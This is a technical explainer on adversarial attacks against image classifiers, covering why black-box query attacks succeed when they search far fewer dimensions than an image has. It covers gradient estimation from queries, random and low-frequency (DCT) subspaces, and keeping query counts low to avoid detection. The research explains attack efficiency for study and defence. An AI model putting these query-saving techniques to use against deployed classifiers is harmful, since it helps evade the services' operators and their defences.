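# Why adversarial search on image classifiers can need far fewer dimensions than the image has

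## Adversarial search, query attacks and the meanings of "dimension"

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In image classification, the alteration is often too small for a person to notice, and people still recognise the original object. Researchers showed in 2013 that deep neural networks have this weakness. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

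An attacker has to search for such an alteration. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers, so the possible alterations fill a space of 150,528 dimensions. Searching all of it should take many queries for an attacker who can only submit images and read the answers, but in practice attackers succeed by searching far fewer dimensions. SimBA, an attack from 2019, alters randomly chosen coordinates. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) reports that as few as 1,665 coordinates, about 1% of the input, gave a success rate above 98.6% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing classifiers. Researchers have offered several explanations, which are hard to compare because the literature uses the word "dimension" for at least four different things.

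### The classifier, its boundary and its gradient

An image is a point x in a space with d axes, one for each pixel value, and d is the input dimension. A classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Let f(x) be the score of the current class minus the highest score among the other classes. The label changes at the points where f(x) falls to zero, which form the decision boundary.

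The input gradient ∇f(x) is the list of f's d derivatives, one per pixel value. It points in the direction that raises the score fastest, so an attacker wants to move the opposite way. Dividing the score gap by the gradient's length gives the margin, f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary. Usage varies, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), for instance, uses the word for the score gap alone. The budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The Euclidean norm measures the perturbation's ordinary length, while the maximum norm measures the largest change to any single value. A common budget for small images is 8/255 in the maximum norm, about 3% of a pixel's range. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose label an attacker can change within the budget.

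A classifier with four inputs shows how these are related. Its score is f(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 2.2, which does not depend on the fourth input. At the starting point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.3. The gradient is (2, 2, 1, 0), which has length 3, so the margin is 0.3/3 = 0.1. The smallest attack moves 0.1 against the gradient, which lowers the first two values by about 0.067 each and the third by about 0.033, and brings the score to exactly zero.

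Now suppose the budget is 0.2 and the attacker may try only perturbations in a search subspace V of dimension k. An attacker who may change only the first two values still succeeds, with a perturbation of length 0.106. One who may change only the last two needs 0.3 and fails. One who may change only the fourth value fails at any budget. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) prove the general rule that, for a linear classifier and the Euclidean norm, the smallest sufficient perturbation in V is the score divided by the length of the part of the gradient that lies in V. The rule holds only approximately for a neural network, because the gradient changes from point to point.

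### What the attacker can observe

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute all d derivatives directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides black-box attacks by what the model returns. Score-based attackers get its confidence scores, while decision-based attackers get only the top label. Both kinds are query attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead crafts the attack on a surrogate model they can fully inspect, then tries it on the target.

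The label alone gives an attacker much less information than the scores. A small step usually leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker learns almost nothing from it. Decision-based attackers, such as Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) in *QEBA*, therefore first find a point on the decision boundary, where a small step flips the label in one direction but not in the opposite one. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) treats score-based attacks as generally stronger and harder to defend against. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, focus instead on decision-based attacks because many deployed services return only a label.

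Attackers in both cases need to limit their queries, because queries cost money on a commercial service and a long run of nearly identical images can alert its operator. NIST identifies the number of queries as the main difficulty and says that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that decision-based attacks can take up to tens of thousands. The gap probably arises partly because many decision-based attackers keep querying after they have changed the label, to make the perturbation as small as possible.

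### What a gradient costs in queries

An attacker who receives scores can recover the gradient by finite differences. In the four-input example, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score from 0.30 to 0.32, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is 2. Repeating this for every input takes four queries, plus one at the starting point. In general, the method takes d + 1 queries, or 2d if the attacker steps both ways along each axis for greater accuracy.

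Estimating a full gradient this way takes too many queries for real images. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the first attack of this kind, reports that one two-sided gradient estimate for Inception-v3, a network with 299 by 299 pixel inputs, takes 536,406 queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradients. The ZOO attack uses fewer queries per step by estimating and updating only a few pixel values at a time.

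Random probing is the usual replacement. The attacker draws a random direction u that changes all the values at once, queries the model at x + σu for some small σ, and computes the slope along u. Weighting each direction by its slope and averaging over B of them gives the estimate

g = (1/B) Σ [(f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x))/σ] uᵢ.

Here B is the number of queries per gradient estimate, not counting the one at x itself. The attacker can set B far below d, but the estimate is then less accurate. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, show that random directions need at least as many evaluations as finite differences to reach the same accuracy, and often considerably more. A method that uses only two evaluations per step has to take steps about d times smaller, so it needs about d times as many.

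Random probing is useful to attackers because a rough gradient is often good enough. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images in *Prior Convictions*. They set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest by coin toss, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. A single step with a maximum-norm budget of 0.05 then changed the label of more than 60% of the images. That gradient estimate is much better than a few probes can give. Li and colleagues calculate that 100 label-only probes over all 150,528 dimensions give an estimate whose cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Probing inside a smaller subspace can improve the estimate if enough of the gradient lies there.

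### Four quantities called dimension

Published figures for the dimension of adversarial examples range from 1 to more than 130,000. They are mostly compatible because they measure different things.

Godfrey and colleagues ask how small a search subspace can be and still contain an adversarial example. They ran a white-box attack on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and let it change only randomly chosen pixel values. Success dropped markedly only when k/d fell below about 10%, or some 15,000 dimensions. This threshold depends on the budget and on how one picks V. In the four-input example, an attack that changes only the first value needs 0.15, which is within the budget of 0.2, but one that changes only the third needs 0.3.

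In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues instead count the mutually perpendicular directions that each fool the model. If the budget is r times the margin, a perturbation needs only 1/r of its length to lie along the gradient, and they prove that r² perpendicular directions can meet this condition at once (rounded down, and never more than d). On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, they found an average of 44.28 such directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. An average of 24.87 directions per image also fooled a second network. These figures don't necessarily indicate many separate weaknesses, because the construction takes all the directions from a single gradient and the count grows with the square of the budget.

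A third quantity is the smallest number of directions that hold most of the total squared length of the gradients at many images, with each gradient scaled to length 1. Dohmatob and colleagues measure this by adding up the k largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the gradient directions. If a few eigenvalues make up most of the total, the same few directions matter for most images. The extreme case is k = 1, a universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern that changes the label of many images.

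Salvatore and colleagues instead measure the spread of the region that a model confidently assigns to a class. Their participation ratio, a count of the directions in which a set of points spreads, exceeds 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a ResNet-50.

For the four-input classifier, these counts are 1, 4, 1 and 4. Changing one well-chosen value is enough to fool it. The budget is twice the margin, so four perpendicular directions each reach the boundary. The gradient is the same at every point, so it spans only one direction. Each class fills roughly half the space and extends along all four axes.

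### One line at each image, or one subspace for many images

At any single image, the gradient of a differentiable classifier is one vector and spans one line, however irregular the classifier is. Liu and colleagues derive from this that the smallest perturbation at an image is a multiple of the difference between two class scores' gradients, so it lies in a space with no more dimensions than there are classes. They conclude that adversarial perturbations are inherently "low-rank".

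The derivation is correct to first order, but it doesn't help a query attacker. The line and the space around it both change with the image, the attacker knows neither before querying, and finding the line takes about d queries. Liu and colleagues' own attack relies on a subspace that they build beforehand from another model's gradients. They also use "rank" in another sense, for the number of singular values a perturbation has when treated as a grid of numbers. Keeping only the top 20% of these raised the median perturbation from 2.27 to 2.44. This kind of rank describes how simple each pattern is, and the patterns for two images could both be simple and still have no direction in common.

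If the gradient at every image pointed in an independent random direction, each image would still have its one line, but no fixed subspace would contain more of the gradients than expected for its dimension, so an attacker would gain nothing by choosing a subspace carefully. In a linear classifier, the line is the same at every image, so an attacker who finds it once can reuse it. Low dimension helps an attacker to the extent that a real network resembles the linear classifier, meaning that the line at a new image lies mostly inside a subspace the attacker could have chosen before sending any query.

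The projection of the gradient onto V is the part of the gradient that lies in V. Its length divided by the gradient's full length is the captured length, ρ. The energy share, ρ², is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in V. A random subspace has an energy share of k/d on average, so dividing ρ² by k/d gives a concentration ratio that averages 1 when V is random. In the four-input example, the first two values have an energy share of 8/9 in half the dimensions, so their concentration ratio is about 1.8. The ratio for the last two values is about 0.2.

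Li and colleagues report a captured length ρ of 0.5 in a subspace V with one sixteenth of the input dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 0.25. The energy share, ρ², is therefore 0.25 in V and about 0.0625 in the random subspace, which gives a concentration ratio of about 4. To first order, the smallest adversarial perturbation within a subspace is the margin divided by ρ, so an attacker needs a perturbation twice the margin in V and about four times the margin in the random subspace. The energy share is hard to interpret without k/d, the fraction of dimensions in the subspace, because a random half of the dimensions already holds about half of the energy.

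There are four explanations of why restricted searches succeed. The first is that any large enough subspace will work, because the margin is so small compared with the budget that even a random subspace contains enough of the gradient. The second starts from the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives. This would place much of the gradient in the low-frequency subspace, which consists of perturbations that vary slowly across the image. The third is that a few gradient directions recur from image to image, so an attacker can learn them from some images, or from a surrogate model, and use them on others. The fourth, held by Salvatore and colleagues, is that the region belonging to each class extends in so many dimensions that every image lies close to it.

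## First view: any large enough subspace contains an adversarial example

The first explanation assumes no special structure in the network. It requires only that the margin be small enough that an attacker who gives up most directions can use a longer perturbation and stay within the allowed size. The extra length is easy to calculate when the boundary is flat, and researchers have measured how well the calculation holds for real networks.

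### The cost of a random subspace when the boundary is flat

For a linear classifier with gradient g, the smallest adversarial perturbation within V has length equal to the margin divided by the captured length ρ. Only g_V, the part of g inside V, affects how the score changes, because the rest of g is perpendicular to every vector in V. A perturbation v lowers the score most when it points directly against g_V, and the score then falls by ‖g_V‖‖v‖. Since ‖g_V‖ = ρ‖g‖, bringing the score f(x) to zero takes a perturbation of length f(x)/(ρ‖g‖), which is the margin f(x)/‖g‖ divided by ρ.

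When V is random, a symmetry argument gives the size of ρ. Projecting a fixed unit vector onto a randomly oriented subspace has the same effect on length as keeping the first k coordinates of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages, so the first k squares add up to k/d on average. The energy share ρ² is therefore about k/d, and the smallest perturbation in V is about √(d/k) times the margin. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times as long as one who can use all of them.

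A subspace can capture unusually little of the gradient, but this is rare when k is large. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves bounds on this variation for linear classifiers with any number of classes. For 1,000 classes and k = 1,505, which is 1% of 150,528, the bounds imply that the smallest perturbation in the subspace is between 9.2 and 11 times the unrestricted one, with a probability of about 98%. For a single random direction, the spread is much wider and the typical factor is √d, or 388. That large factor is why a network can be very sensitive to attacks and still tolerate random noise.

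### When the boundary curves

A real network's boundary is curved, and a restricted attacker reaches it far from the point nearest the image. At k/d = 1%, the perturbation is ten times as long as the shortest distance to the boundary, so nearly all of its movement is sideways. If the boundary bends away over that distance, the attacker has to go further or may never reach it.

Fawzi and colleagues use balls to measure how much the boundary bends. At each boundary point, they take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there and fits entirely inside that side's region. R is the smallest radius of all these balls, and the curvature is 1/R. They prove that if R is at least about 5d/k times the distance to the boundary, the √(d/k) law still holds, to within factors of about 0.875 and 1.45 when k is large. At k/d = 1%, this condition requires R to be at least about 500 times that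 distance.

The d/k in the curvature condition comes from simple geometry. If the distance to the boundary is r, the attacker moves sideways by about s = r√(d/k). Over that distance, a sphere of radius R curves away from its tangent plane by about s²/2R. At the smallest permitted R, this is a tenth of r, too little to invalidate the calculation. The condition applies separately to the boundary with each nearby class, so it allows sharp corners where two boundaries meet.

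R is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues tested the law itself. They used four networks: LeNet on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the smallest perturbation in the full space and in a random subspace, then compared the ratio of the second to the first with the predicted √(d/k). The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction for every subspace size from 25% of the dimensions down to 1%. At 1%, it was 1.04 times the prediction for both ImageNet networks, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.08. Individual results varied more on MNIST, where 1% of the dimensions is only about eight.

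This agreement is evidence that the boundary is fairly flat, but it isn't evidence for or against gradients concentrating in particular directions. A randomly oriented subspace captures k/d of the gradient's energy on average, even if every gradient in the network points the same way. The measurements are therefore compatible with all four explanations. They do establish that an attacker who can perturb an image by about ten times the margin doesn't need gradients to concentrate.

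Fawzi and colleagues also tried a far-from-random subspace, built from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different sizes and positions. It had about one dimension for every 228 in the image. A combination of these words too faint to see changed an image's label to "pineapple". For a random subspace of that size, the law predicts a perturbation about 15 times as large as the unrestricted one.

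More recent measurements suggest why the law works so well. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) calculated the curvature at boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 test images, using ResNet-50 networks with smooth activation functions. The boundary curved notably less within random subspaces than within subspaces built from adversarial directions, because a random subspace mostly misses the few directions in which the boundary bends sharply. Fawzi and colleagues' condition depends on the most sharply curved point anywhere on the boundary, so it is probably much stricter than necessary.

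### From perturbation length to success rate

An attacker usually has a fixed perturbation budget, often in the maximum norm, and wants to know how often an attack will succeed. Godfrey and colleagues measured this for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They used projected gradient descent, a white-box attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the budget. Each attack took 16 steps within a random subspace drawn separately for each image. They tested 32 budgets and 32 values of the subspace dimension k on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and eight of each on 10,000 ImageNet images.

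In nearly all the experiments, V was a randomly chosen set of pixel values. Godfrey and colleagues tried randomly oriented subspaces only on MNIST with the Euclidean norm, where the results were similar. They also counted any wrong label as a success, including labels that were wrong before the attack. The ResNet-50 was about 73% accurate, so the attack's success rate on it started at about 27%.

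For each k, they plotted the success rate against the budget. The curves had nearly the same shape and differed only in horizontal scale. The p-norm of a perturbation is (Σ|vᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which gives the Euclidean norm at p = 2 and approaches the maximum norm as p goes to infinity. For a budget ε in the p-norm, the success rate depended on ε and k almost entirely through one quantity,

ε(k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

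With the Euclidean norm, q is 2 and the quantity is ε√(k/d), which matches the result from Fawzi and colleagues. With the maximum norm, q is 1 and the quantity is εk/d.

The formula follows from the linear classifier. An attacker with budget ε can change the score by at most ε times the q-norm of the gradient values in V. If V is a random set of k pixel values, the sum of |gᵢ|^q over V averages k/d of the sum over all d values. Taking the q-th root gives the factor (k/d)^(1/q).

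Restricting an attacker to fewer pixel values increases the perturbation size they need by a larger factor in the maximum norm than in the Euclidean norm. In the Euclidean norm, an attacker who loses 99% of the values can change the remaining 1% more without increasing the perturbation's length. In the maximum norm, the unrestricted attacker already changes every value by the full ε, so an attacker who loses 99% of the values cannot change the rest more and loses about 99% of the effect. At k/d = 1%, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation 10 times as large in the Euclidean norm and 100 times as large in the maximum norm.

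Suppose that changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 1/255 is just enough to fool a network. An attacker limited to 1,505 random values has to change each one by about 100/255, or 39% of its range. The perturbation's Euclidean length rises tenfold, as expected, from 1.5 to 15.2. If the unrestricted attack needed 3/255, the restricted one would need 300/255, which is more than a pixel value's entire range, so the attack would fail at any budget.

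The table shows how many times the unrestricted budget an attacker needs, for an image with 150,528 values.

| Norm of the budget | 10% of pixel values | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes (p = 1), estimated | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Euclidean (p = 2) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Maximum (p = ∞) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The formula fails at p = 1, where the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. The exponent 1/q is then zero, so k should make no difference. The best attack on a linear classifier changes only the most sensitive pixel value, so leaving out other values doesn't weaken it. But a small random set will probably leave out the most sensitive value, and Godfrey and colleagues found that success did fall in the smallest subspaces.

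They then estimated how much smaller the largest of k gradient values is than the largest of d, assuming the values are normally distributed. The first row of the table comes from this estimate. On MNIST, the estimate worked reasonably well for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones. Success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell at the largest budgets, although a larger budget should never reduce it, so the attack itself may also have worked badly at p = 1.

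The formula contains no threshold of its own, so the 10% threshold on ImageNet depends on the attack budget. In the maximum norm, an attacker with 10% of the pixel values succeeds about as often as an unrestricted attacker with a tenth of the budget. If the success rate drops markedly when the attacker controls less than 10% of them, the budgets were around ten times larger than an unrestricted attack needed. With a tighter budget, the drop would come at a larger share of the dimensions.

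The hundredfold increase in the maximum-norm budget applies when the attacker is restricted to a subset of the pixel values. Godfrey and colleagues did not test randomly oriented subspaces in this norm, but these should require a smaller budget because they contain perturbations that spread over the whole image. If the gradient values follow a normal distribution and the attacker moves against the gradient's projection onto V, the largest of the 150,528 pixel-value changes is about 4.6 times the typical one. At k/d = 1%, this attacker needs a little under 40 times the budget of an attacker who can search the whole space.

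### Why the margin might be so small

Under this view, a random 1% of the dimensions is enough only if the margin is at most about a tenth of the Euclidean budget. The view does not explain why images lie so close to the boundary.

High dimension alone may be enough to produce adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at a Euclidean distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to a constant factor, and that a single gradient step finds one. For an image with 150,528 values, 1/√d is about 0.26%. These networks are untrained, so their small margins cannot come from anything learned. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow too much from one layer to the next.

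If the √(d/k) law also holds for such a network, the smallest adversarial perturbation in a random subspace has length about √(d/k) × ‖x‖/√d = ‖x‖/√k, which doesn't depend on the input dimension d. A perturbation 5% as long as the image would then need about 400 random dimensions, whether the image had ten thousand values or ten million. Attacks on a large image would need only a tiny fraction of its dimensions simply because d is large. The figure of 400 is rough, because the constant factor could change it considerably and a trained network can have larger or smaller margins than a random one.

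Dohmatob and colleagues give more general lower bounds on the fooling rate for any subspace, based on the margins and on how well the subspace lines up with the gradients. However, a guarantee that an adversarial example exists doesn't make it easier to find. Searching a random subspace saves no queries, because the part of the gradient it captures shrinks along with the number of directions to probe.

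### Counting perpendicular directions

The perpendicular directions that Tramèr and colleagues counted in 2017 are weaker evidence that adversarial examples are plentiful than they might seem. Fully connected networks had an average of 44.28 directions per image, and 24.87 that transferred, but convolutional networks had only 15.18 and 2.24. The lemma behind the count shows that it also depends heavily on the budget.

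Let α be the share of the gradient's effect that each direction has to keep. A unit vector r meets this condition if g·r ≥ α‖g‖. The lemma states that at most ⌊1/α²⌋ perpendicular unit vectors can meet it at once, and never more than d. The proof has two parts:

- **No larger number is possible.** The squared components of g along perpendicular directions add up to at most ‖g‖². Each direction that meets the condition accounts for at least α²‖g‖², so there is room for at most 1/α² of them.
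- **This number is achievable.** Take m = ⌊1/α²⌋ perpendicular axes, assuming m is no greater than d, and rotate them together until g lies along their diagonal. Each axis then has a component of ‖g‖/√m along g, which is at least α‖g‖.

To apply the lemma, Tramèr and colleagues require a perturbation of length ε to raise the network's loss by at least γ. If g is the gradient of the loss, this gives α = γ/(ε‖g‖). The paper inverts this ratio, printing ε‖g‖/γ, and repeats the error in the explanation that follows, where the number of directions grows with γ. The printed ratio would exceed 1 whenever a perturbation of length ε could raise the loss by more than γ, and the lemma would then allow no directions. The error probably did not affect the experiments, because the researchers tried several values of γ and kept the set with the most successful directions.

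With α = 0.15, 1/α² is 44.4, so the lemma allows 44 directions. A flat boundary at 15% of the budget is enough to produce the average that Tramèr and colleagues found. The convolutional network's count corresponds to an α of about 0.26. These numbers measure how far the budget exceeds what the attacker needs.

The match is not exact. Tramèr and colleagues used a Euclidean budget of 5 and, on a similar network, measured an average distance to the boundary of 1.64 in the adversarial direction. This gives an α of about 0.33 and only nine directions. Part of the difference probably comes from averaging, because a few images with very small margins have very high counts and raise the average.

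Another part may come from the researchers clipping pixel values to the valid range, which changes a perturbation's direction. Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of clipped perturbations was exactly perpendicular. Most of an MNIST image is black, so clipping removes any darkening of those pixels and leaves only the brightening. This could make different perturbations partly alike.

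Tramèr and colleagues call a space of about 25 dimensions large, and the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* likewise describes many adversarial directions. But 25 is only about 3% of the 784 values in an MNIST image. "Large" and "many" mean little here without the perturbation budget and the classifier's margin.

Tramèr and colleagues also looked for directions that did not all depend on one gradient. They approximated the loss, including its curvature, found the best perturbation, and then searched for the best one perpendicular to it. The first perturbation lay almost exactly along the gradient, and the second did not fool the network. This method found an average of 1.00 directions per image.

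Paiton and colleagues have since found many more with a more thorough search. They looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on, keeping every pixel value in range without clipping. They found 50 directions for each of their 100 CIFAR-10 images and stopped there. For a network with standard training, the tenth perturbation was at most 0.25 long for about 90% of the images the network classified correctly, and at most 0.5 long for all of them. For a network trained on adversarial examples, the tenth perturbation was at most 0.5 long for only about 4%.

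A large budget and a single gradient cannot account for these directions. When a boundary is flat, moving perpendicular to the gradient does not change the score. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an image has nine score gaps, and a linear network would have at most nine independent gradients. The search would then find at most nine directions, apart from small effects of the limits on pixel values. It found 50, so the boundary must curve. This is compatible with the nearly flat boundary in random subspaces, because Paiton and colleagues searched specifically for directions in which the boundary bends towards the image.

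## Second view: input gradients are smooth across the image

If neighbouring pixels have similar derivatives, an attacker can change them together without making the attack much less effective. The choice of subspace therefore matters in this view, unlike in the first, and the attacker can make it before seeing the network or the image.

### How similar neighbouring derivatives need to be

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether gradients are smooth across the image, using 5,000 ImageNet images. They divided each gradient into square tiles, separately for each colour, and replaced every derivative with the average of its tile. The cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and the original stayed fairly high even for large tiles.

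That cosine similarity equals the captured length ρ. Averaging within tiles projects the gradient onto the subspace of perturbations that are constant across each tile, and the cosine between a vector and its projection is the projection's length divided by the vector's. With tiles of t by t pixels, the subspace has d/t² dimensions, so a random subspace of the same size would give a cosine of about 1/t. For 4 by 4 tiles, a cosine clearly above 0.25 is therefore evidence of smoothness.

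Even a weak correlation between derivatives has a large effect. Suppose the 16 derivatives in a 4 by 4 block have mean zero, equal variance s² and a correlation r between every pair. The variance of their sum is 16s² from the individual derivatives plus 240rs² from the pairs, so the variance of their average is s²(1 + 15r)/16. Filling the block with that average gives an expected energy of s²(1 + 15r), compared with 16s² for the original block. The average therefore holds (1 + 15r)/16 of the expected energy in one sixteenth of the dimensions.

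With r = 0, the share is 6.25%, the same as for a random subspace. With r = 0.2, it is 25%, which gives a concentration ratio of 4 and ρ = 0.5. Li and colleagues report the same ρ for a subspace of this relative size, so neighbouring derivatives would not have to be very alike to explain their figure.

Larger blocks give a higher concentration ratio only if the correlation extends far enough. An 8 by 8 block with r = 0.2 throughout would hold 21% of the energy in 1.6% of the dimensions, a ratio of nearly 14. If the larger distances lowered the average correlation to 0.05, the share would be 6.5% and the ratio back to about 4.

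### Two ways to build a smooth subspace

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) represents an image as a sum of waves. In a row of N pixels numbered from 0, wave j has the value cos[π(i + ½)j/N] at pixel i. Wave 0 is constant, and waves with a higher j oscillate faster. Each two-dimensional pattern is a horizontal wave multiplied by a vertical one. The patterns are mutually perpendicular, so when each is scaled to length 1, the energy in any group of them is the sum of their squared coefficients.

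If a row of four derivatives has the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, the two slowest waves in the transform hold 99.5% of the energy. If the same values come in the order 3, −3, 1, −1, those two waves hold only 12%. A random half of the dimensions would hold 50% on average in both cases.

An attacker builds a low-frequency subspace by keeping only the patterns that vary slowly both horizontally and vertically. Keeping the lowest quarter of frequencies on each axis of a 224 by 224 image leaves 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 of the 150,528 dimensions, or 6.25%. The attacker chooses random coefficients for these patterns, sets all other coefficients to zero and reverses the transform to get a perturbation.

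Bilinear upsampling is an alternative to DCT patterns. The attacker chooses values on a coarse grid and enlarges it to full size by interpolating between neighbouring grid points. A 56 by 56 grid for each of the three colours also gives 9,408 dimensions. Each grid value changes a small patch of pixels, most strongly in the middle, whereas each DCT pattern covers the whole image. Neighbouring patches overlap, so these directions are not perpendicular. Both methods exclude most perturbations that alternate from one pixel to the next.

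### How backpropagation smooths a gradient, and how it roughens one

In a convolutional layer, each output is a weighted sum of a small patch of inputs, often 3 by 3, and the grid of weights is called the kernel. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, multiplies each output's derivative by the same weights and passes the results back to the nine inputs in its patch. Each input therefore receives contributions from nine outputs, and two adjacent inputs share six of those outputs.

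Two adjacent inputs that share outputs don't necessarily have similar derivatives, because the weights connecting them to each output can differ. If the derivatives with respect to the outputs are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the derivatives at adjacent inputs depends only on the kernel. It is 2/3 for a 3×3 kernel with equal weights and −2/3 if the weights are equal in size but alternate in sign like a checkerboard. A kernel with −1, 0 and 1 in every row gives a correlation of 2/3 between vertical neighbours and zero between horizontal ones.

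Kernels in trained networks are mostly smooth. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) reports that in a VGG16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, most of the DCT energy of the 3 by 3 kernels was in the constant pattern and simple ramps. At initialization, the energy was spread evenly over all the patterns. Random kernels would give neighbouring inputs a correlation of zero on average, so this source of smoothness appears to come from training.

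Average pooling, which shrinks a layer by averaging small windows, smooths the gradient whatever the weights are. In a 2 by 2 window, each of the four inputs receives a quarter of the output's derivative, so the four derivatives are identical. Each additional pooling layer spreads a single derivative from a later layer over a larger patch.

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, so in a window of four inputs, the largest receives the whole derivative and the other three receive nothing. Replacing the derivatives 1, 0, 0 and 0 with their average keeps 25% of their energy (the sum of their squares), the same as for a random direction in four dimensions on average. A max-pooling layer therefore adds no smoothness of its own, and it breaks up any smoothness that comes from later layers.

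Strides also roughen the gradient. A convolution with a stride of 2 computes an output only at every second position along each axis. With a 3 by 3 kernel, an input away from the edges feeds one, two or four outputs depending on its position, in a pattern that repeats every two pixels. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) identifies the backward pass through such layers as a source of checkerboard patterns. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2 by 2 kernel whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The gradient of the summed outputs repeats those four values across the whole input, and the block averages again hold only 25% of its energy. In the extreme case of a 1 by 1 kernel with a stride of 2, three quarters of the inputs receive no gradient, as *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*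 (2023) points out.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced the gradient backwards through a ResNet-50 and found that its high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet-50 had similar jumps, so the architecture is enough to produce them. Gradients in networks that used average pooling instead of max pooling had clearly less high-frequency content.

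They also predicted the network's output at nearby points using the gradient with its high frequencies removed. The predictions were almost as accurate as with the full gradient, so they concluded that the high frequencies are noise. This is only partly true for an attacker, because the gradient consists of exact derivatives and a tiny step along its high-frequency part does change the score. But a larger step can change which input is largest in a max-pooling window, which moves the derivative to another pixel. The smooth part of the gradient is therefore probably more useful over a realistic step than its share of the energy suggests.

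### Guo, Frank and Weinberger's tests

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, took the idea from image compression. JPEG can discard much of an image's high-frequency content because most of what people recognise is in the low frequencies. Guo et al. thought it plausible that networks learn to respond mainly to the same frequencies, and postulated that adversarial perturbations are more common there. They measured how well attacks worked with and without a low-frequency restriction, but did not test the claim about learning or measure the gradient's energy.

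They first added random noise to 1,000 ImageNet images and passed the results to a ResNet-50. White noise, drawn from all 150,528 dimensions, changed the predicted label least often. Noise of the same Euclidean length changed the label most often when they drew it from about the lowest eighth of frequencies on each axis, which leaves 2,352 dimensions.

This result is evidence that the gradient is concentrated in the low frequencies. For a linear classifier, a random perturbation in V typically has to be about √k/ρ times as long as the margin to reach the boundary, while white noise has to be about √d times as long. White noise therefore has to be longer by a factor of ρ√(d/k), which is the square root of the concentration ratio. If the low frequencies held only their proportional share of the gradient, both kinds of noise would work equally well.

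Guo and colleagues then ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, a white-box method that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The table shows their average squared pixel changes converted to Euclidean lengths, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column shows the length that the flat-boundary law predicts for a random subspace, which is the unrestricted length times √(d/k).

| Frequencies kept on each axis | Dimensions | Success rate | Perturbation length | Prediction for a random subspace |
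|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 | 16 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 | 33 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56% | 4.8 | 65 |

In 2,352 dimensions, the perturbation was only 1.6 times as long as the unrestricted one, instead of eight times. If the boundary were flat, this would mean that about 40% of the gradient's energy was in 1.6% of the dimensions. That is probably too high, since Li and colleagues found only 25% in a subspace four times as large, although on a different network. The unrestricted attack may have missed the shortest perturbations, or the boundary may curve towards the image in low-frequency directions. The length stops growing in the last row, probably because the average leaves out the 44% of images on which the attack failed.

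### Query counts with a low-frequency restriction

Guo and colleagues also restricted two existing query attacks to low frequencies. The boundary attack is decision-based and starts from random noise that the network already misclassifies. In each iteration, the attacker adds a random perturbation, rescales the result so that it is no further from the original image, and then moves a little closer to the original. The attacker keeps the new image only if the network still misclassifies it. Guo and colleagues used only low frequencies in the random perturbation.

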